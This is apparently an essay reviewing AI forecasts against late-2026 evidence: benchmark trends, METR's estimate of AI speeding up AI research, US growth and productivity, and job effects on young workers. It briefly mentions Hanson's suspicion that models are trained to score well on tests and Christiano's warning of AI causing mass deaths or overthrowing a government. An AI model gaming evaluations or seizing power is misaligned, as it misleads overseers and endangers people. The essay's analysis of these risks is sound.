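The 2022 tournament in which superforecasters and experts failed to persuade each other about AI also included short-term questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the results for the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The table shows the probability each group assigned to four things AI later did.

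| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems for school students) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

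Both groups were too cautious, the superforecasters much more so. The experts gave each of the four results at least twice the probability that the superforecasters did. Each result on its own favours the experts' view of AI by a factor of two to four. Together they would favour it by about 65 to one if they were independent, but they all reflect the same surprise, that language models improved faster than people expected. The true combined factor is therefore probably closer to that of a single result.

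Over all the questions, the experts and the superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups expected too much progress on green technology. The experts predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters predicted $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Experts in both fields expected more progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on hydrogen. The more accurate forecasters didn't tend to give higher or lower estimates of extinction risk. The tournament also didn't test economists as a group.

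A simple rule that extended the current trend did better than the individual forecasters, partly because many of the questions were about things that change slowly. Each side can find some support in this result, since extending the trend in AI's abilities leads to extremely capable machines within a few years, while extending the trend in US output leads to growth of about 2 percent a year.

Even people who study AI progress for a living have underestimated it. Ajeya Cotra of METR published her predictions for 2026 on 14 January. Weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), she already thought her software forecasts for the year were much too conservative.

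AI has kept improving quickly since then. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours. In mathematics, the best score on the hardest tier of Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark was about 5 percent in July 2025. By September 2026 it was 97.6 percent on a revised version, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

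METR's figures also allow an early check on the curves in the first AI 2027 model. Starting from one hour in March 2025, the horizon reaches 22 hours in November 2026 if it doubles every 4.5 months, and 48 hours if each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last. The actual figure is 27 hours, which is closer to steady doubling. But the latest doubling time is 3.6 months, about halfway between the steady curve's 4.5 months and the 2.5 months that the steepening curve has reached by now. The comparison is only approximate because METR has changed its tasks since March 2025, but it does rule out the marked slowdown that many sceptics expected.

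### Benchmarks and real work

METR needs tasks that a program can score, and AI may be improving unusually fast at those tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a clear speed-up in progress that coincided with the first reasoning models in 2024. Epoch AI warns that work that is harder to check may not have seen the same speed-up, because developers can't train models on it as easily.

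Data from inside an AI company support the warning. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents complete real research tasks without help.

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

A curve fitted to these figures suggests that agents had a 50 percent success rate on tasks of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. The October figure is less than a tenth of METR's 27 hours. The increase implies a doubling about every five months, which is slower than METR's pace but still very fast. The calculation is rough because it extends the curve beyond the tasks OpenAI counted, and success varies widely with the type of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent at writing the code that serves models to users.

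In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that forecasts based on benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do at work. He finds that the length of real work tasks OpenAI's models could complete with 80 percent reliability grew far more slowly between June and October than either AI 2027 or METR's trend would predict. Naam is right about the gap, and it matters for economic forecasts because employers pay for real work. But if the length of tasks AI can complete kept doubling every five months, it would still grow from two hours to a full working week in under two years.

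### Is AI speeding up AI research?

METR sent four researchers to Anthropic for 11 weeks to measure how much AI is speeding up its own development. According to the findings quoted by the blogger Zvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the researchers estimated that AI capabilities there have been advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times. They thought AI had probably caused most of the acceleration.

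Outsiders can't check this properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help competitors. METR also depends on the company's goodwill for access, as critics point out in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

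If the estimate is about right, it's the best evidence so far for the research loop. It surprised even people who already took the loop seriously. According to Zvi, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) says he now expects AI to automate AI research much sooner than he did before. He has changed his view less on whether progress would then keep accelerating with a fixed supply of chips. Research has roughly doubled in speed without running short of computing power for experiments, which he thinks rules out the strong bottleneck views he has seen economists endorse. But a shortage could still appear later, which he always considered more likely. Part of the recent acceleration came from a new training method that worked well, which may not happen again.

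Davidson's point applies to economists who thought research would hit a bottleneck immediately, but not to Jones and Tonetti's argument, which is about bottlenecks in the rest of the economy. For example, a company can develop AI twice as fast without speeding up house construction.

### The US economy in late 2026

US GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest in three years, according to The Standard's *US third-quarter GDP growth revised sharply higher* (2026). One good quarter means little, because growth varies widely from quarter to quarter. It was 2.2 percent in the quarter before, and *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) shows it rising from 0.1 percent at the start of 2025 to 4 percent in the next quarter, then falling to 0.2 percent by the end of the year.

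AI investment is part of the boom. Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026) reports that spending on information-processing equipment rose at an annual rate of 37.4 percent in the first estimate for the third quarter. Economists disagree about how much AI investment adds to GDP growth. Capital Economics puts the contribution at 0.3 percentage points in 2025 and about the same in 2026, according to CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular — and a powerful motor of economic growth* (2026). Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo estimates 1.3 points, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026).

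CBS News also cites Federal Reserve researchers as saying that AI-related spending accounted for about 20 percent of GDP over the preceding year. That must mean 20 percent of GDP growth, since a fifth of GDP would be over $6 trillion, and the article puts this year's spending by the largest data-centre builders at about $800 billion. If the economy grew 2 percent, AI-related spending would have contributed 0.4 percentage points.

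Imports may explain much of the gap between 0.3 and 1.3. When a company buys a $40,000 server from abroad, investment and imports both rise by $40,000. Statisticians subtract imports when they calculate GDP, so GDP doesn't change. The largest builders are doubling their spending this year. The extra $400 billion is about 1.3 percent of US GDP, so Slok may be counting the spending before subtracting imports. Federal Reserve economists Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) find in *The AI Buildout and the Economy* that imports cancel out much of the boost in some quarters.

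None of these figures tests Acemoglu's estimate, which covers what people gain by using AI and leaves out the money companies spend building it. Productivity is a better test. Output per hour rose at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). It has risen 2.2 percent a year since late 2019, up from 1.5 percent between 2007 and 2019. That increase of 0.7 percentage points is ten times what Acemoglu expects from AI.

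But that improvement began three years before ChatGPT. Over the latest year, while AI was spreading, productivity grew 2.1 percent, slightly less than the average since 2019. Carollo, Crane and colleagues also conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026) that the improvement mostly predates generative AI and that AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far. They still think large and lasting effects are likely.

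If AI were already raising productivity a lot, productivity should be growing faster in industries that suit AI, such as finance and information, than in industries such as construction. Soto and colleagues find that it is, but this was also true before generative AI, and the gap hasn't clearly widened. They say the economy is in a "buildout phase".

One reason for the small effect is that most firms don't use AI. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (Allen, 2026) uses a Census Bureau survey to put the share that do at about 18 percent at the end of 2025. A year later it is a quarter, according to Fortune. If the share keeps rising by seven points a year, half of all firms will be using AI by the middle of 2030. The share of firms using AI is also a poor measure of how much they use it. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed executives for *AI, Productivity, and Work* and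 found that use was widespread but shallow, and that measured productivity gains were smaller than executives believed.

Workers' share of output looks more like what the automation models predict. The Tribune reports that it fell to 53.0 percent in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. But the share has been falling since about 2000, so AI can't be the main cause.

### Which predictions are due?

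Very few of the economic predictions have reached their dates.

| Prediction | Due | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo: an intelligence explosion in 2027 | End of 2027 | Open |
| Median economist in the 2026 survey: growth of 2.5% a year | End of 2029 | Open, and growth is not far from this |
| Amodei: AI could push unemployment to 10–20% | 2030 | Open, with unemployment at 4.0% |
| Moll and Ho: no year of 15% growth in GDP per person | End of 2033 | Open |
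| Acemoglu: at most 0.66% more productivity over ten years | Mid-2030s | Open, with no large effect visible |

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* recounts that Amodei suggested in 2025 that AI could raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within five years. The rate was 4.0 percent in November 2026, according to HRD America. Reaching even 10 percent would put about 10 million more Americans out of work. But the rate rose from 5 to 10 percent in under two years during the financial crisis, so a low rate in 2026 counts only slightly against him. If the rate is still near 4 percent at the end of 2029, his prediction will look very bad.

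Amodei said "could", so even a clear miss is hard to hold against him. Some newer warnings have the same problem. Mother Jones quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, as seeing a "reasonable chance" that within six months AI would cause a disaster with very many deaths or the overthrow of the government. If neither has happened by May 2027, someone who meant 10 percent won't have been proved wrong. Forecasters who want credit later need to give a number now, and preferably many, as the tournament's participants did.

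### Are young workers losing jobs to AI?

The most disputed evidence of harm to jobs concerns early-career workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that among Americans aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13 percent relative to other jobs after generative AI spread. Older workers in the same occupations saw little effect. One would expect this if AI can do a beginner's tasks but not yet those of an experienced colleague.

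Humlum and Vestergaard found the same pattern in Denmark, but the decline wasn't linked to whether firms had adopted generative AI. If AI were doing the beginners' work, firms that use it should have cut back more than firms that don't. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* summarises both studies and suggests that the decline may reflect other changes in demand, in how firms organise work or in the supply of workers.

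The Danish result is a serious problem for the simplest explanation, but it doesn't rule out AI as a cause. A firm might stop hiring juniors because it expects to use AI next year, or it might lose business to a competitor that already uses it. Either would hurt young workers at firms that don't use AI. These explanations are harder to test, and so far they are only possibilities.

Wage data haven't settled whose predictions are right. Davis found that employment in highly exposed sectors has lagged since late 2022 but that wages there haven't fallen, and Brynjolfsson and his co-authors saw wages in exposed jobs rise. Average pay can rise just because there are fewer low-paid workers. If a firm has ten juniors on $50,000 and ten seniors on $100,000, the average is $75,000. If it cuts five juniors, the average rises to about $83,000, even though nobody got a raise.

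Even if the 13 percent decline is real, it would barely show in national unemployment. Suppose 12 million Americans aged 22 to 25 have jobs, a quarter of them in the most exposed occupations. A 13 percent fall in those occupations would be 390,000 jobs, or 0.2 percent of the labour force, and some of those people would have found other work. The study is therefore compatible with an unemployment rate of 4.0 percent and isn't evidence that mass unemployment has begun. Carollo and colleagues think AI is having some effect on early-career workers and a few narrow occupations, with most of the transition still to come.

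### Why growth figures can't settle it yet

Small changes in growth are very hard to see. Quarterly growth rates have recently varied by about two percentage points around their average. To distinguish a lasting change of size $d$ from that noise with reasonable confidence takes roughly

$$n = \left(\frac{2 \times 2}{d}\right)^2$$

quarters of data, if the quarters are independent and everything else about the economy stays the same.

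| Lasting change in annual growth | Data needed |
|---|---|
| 0.07 points (Acemoglu) | about 800 years |
| 1 point (the survey's economists, if AI progress is rapid) | 4 years |
| 2.5 points (near Moll and Imas's baseline) | 8 months |
| 10 points or more | one quarter |

GDP growth could never confirm Acemoglu's estimate, although a large enough boom could refute it. The recent revision of one quarter's growth from 3.4 to 4.3 percent changed measured output by about 0.2 percent, which is more than his estimate implies AI has added since he published it.

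The same arithmetic also helps economists, because an explosion in growth would be obvious almost as soon as it started, so we can be sure it hasn't. But we can't infer much from this about whether one will start in 2029, since growth arrives late in most of the models that predict it will be fast.

GDP also misses part of what AI does for people. Suppose someone used to pay an accountant $300 to prepare a tax return and now does it at home with a free chatbot. GDP doesn't include the work done at home, so it falls by $300 unless the person spends that money on something else. Soto and colleagues add that statisticians often infer the output of services from revenue, so when AI lowers the price of a service, its output can appear to fall. When a firm uses AI to make other products, AI's contribution is spread across them and is hard to trace.

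These gaps could easily hide gains as small as Acemoglu's, but they couldn't hide a transformation, because people would notice it. For growth to be 10 percent while the official figure was 2, the missing part would have to grow by about $2.5 trillion every year. That is more than $9,000 worth of new free services for each American adult, with another $9,000 the year after.

### Three readings of the same record

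The writer Richard Hanania thinks AI insiders were clearly right that AI would get much better very fast. But they also predicted that it would transform the world, and he asks where the growth and the job losses are. He finds their absence more puzzling because the insiders were right about the technology.

The economist Robin Hanson, who built the 2001 model of full automation, is less puzzled. In a late-2026 post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, he argues that AI's big gains are mostly in mathematics and coding, and that these skills may not transfer to other jobs. A country that trained all its people in mathematics wouldn't get rich selling mathematical advice, because the world doesn't want that much of it. He expects even very rapid gains in those two abilities to take decades to spread through the economy. He also doubts METR's finding, which he thinks could reflect a one-time jump or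 companies training their models to score well on the tests.

Some of Hanson's evidence is weaker than his argument. He notes that the total pay of programmers hasn't noticeably risen, as economists would expect if AI had made them much more productive. But total pay would rise only if customers bought a lot more software when it got cheaper, which didn't happen with farm products. Hanson also writes that AI companies' revenue has levelled off far below what their spending requires, whereas Carollo and colleagues, who did most of their analysis in June, describe it as growing extremely fast. Both could be true if the slowdown is recent.

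His readers make a better case for patience. One points out that software engineers have had really useful AI agents for only about a year, and that few companies have been through a full cycle of annual reviews and hiring plans since. Another imagines using AI to make a piece of shared code three times faster, but having colleagues reject it because they can't yet trust or understand it. Both describe delays that would eventually end, but Hanson could answer that economists have seen such delays last for decades.

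Zvi reads the record the opposite way. He thinks AI research is several months ahead of the AI 2027 timeline, and that a naive extrapolation puts AI capable of fully improving itself less than a year away. He allows that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear. Kokotajlo, whose forecast had moved later and then earlier again, told readers in November that the intelligence explosion seems to be coming in 2027 after all.

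Federal Reserve chair Kevin Warsh holds a milder form of optimism. He said in November that AI could "supercharge idea generation" and keep growth well above its long-run average (Rugaber, 2026, *Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact*). Many of his colleagues are less optimistic.

Hanson and Zvi disagree about whether AI's progress in coding and mathematics carries over to other work, which people can test before GDP responds. If Zvi is right that it does, agents should soon do much better at the messy tasks where OpenAI's agents still fail three times out of four. Hanson's view implies that agents will improve slowly at those tasks even as their scores on checkable problems keep rising.
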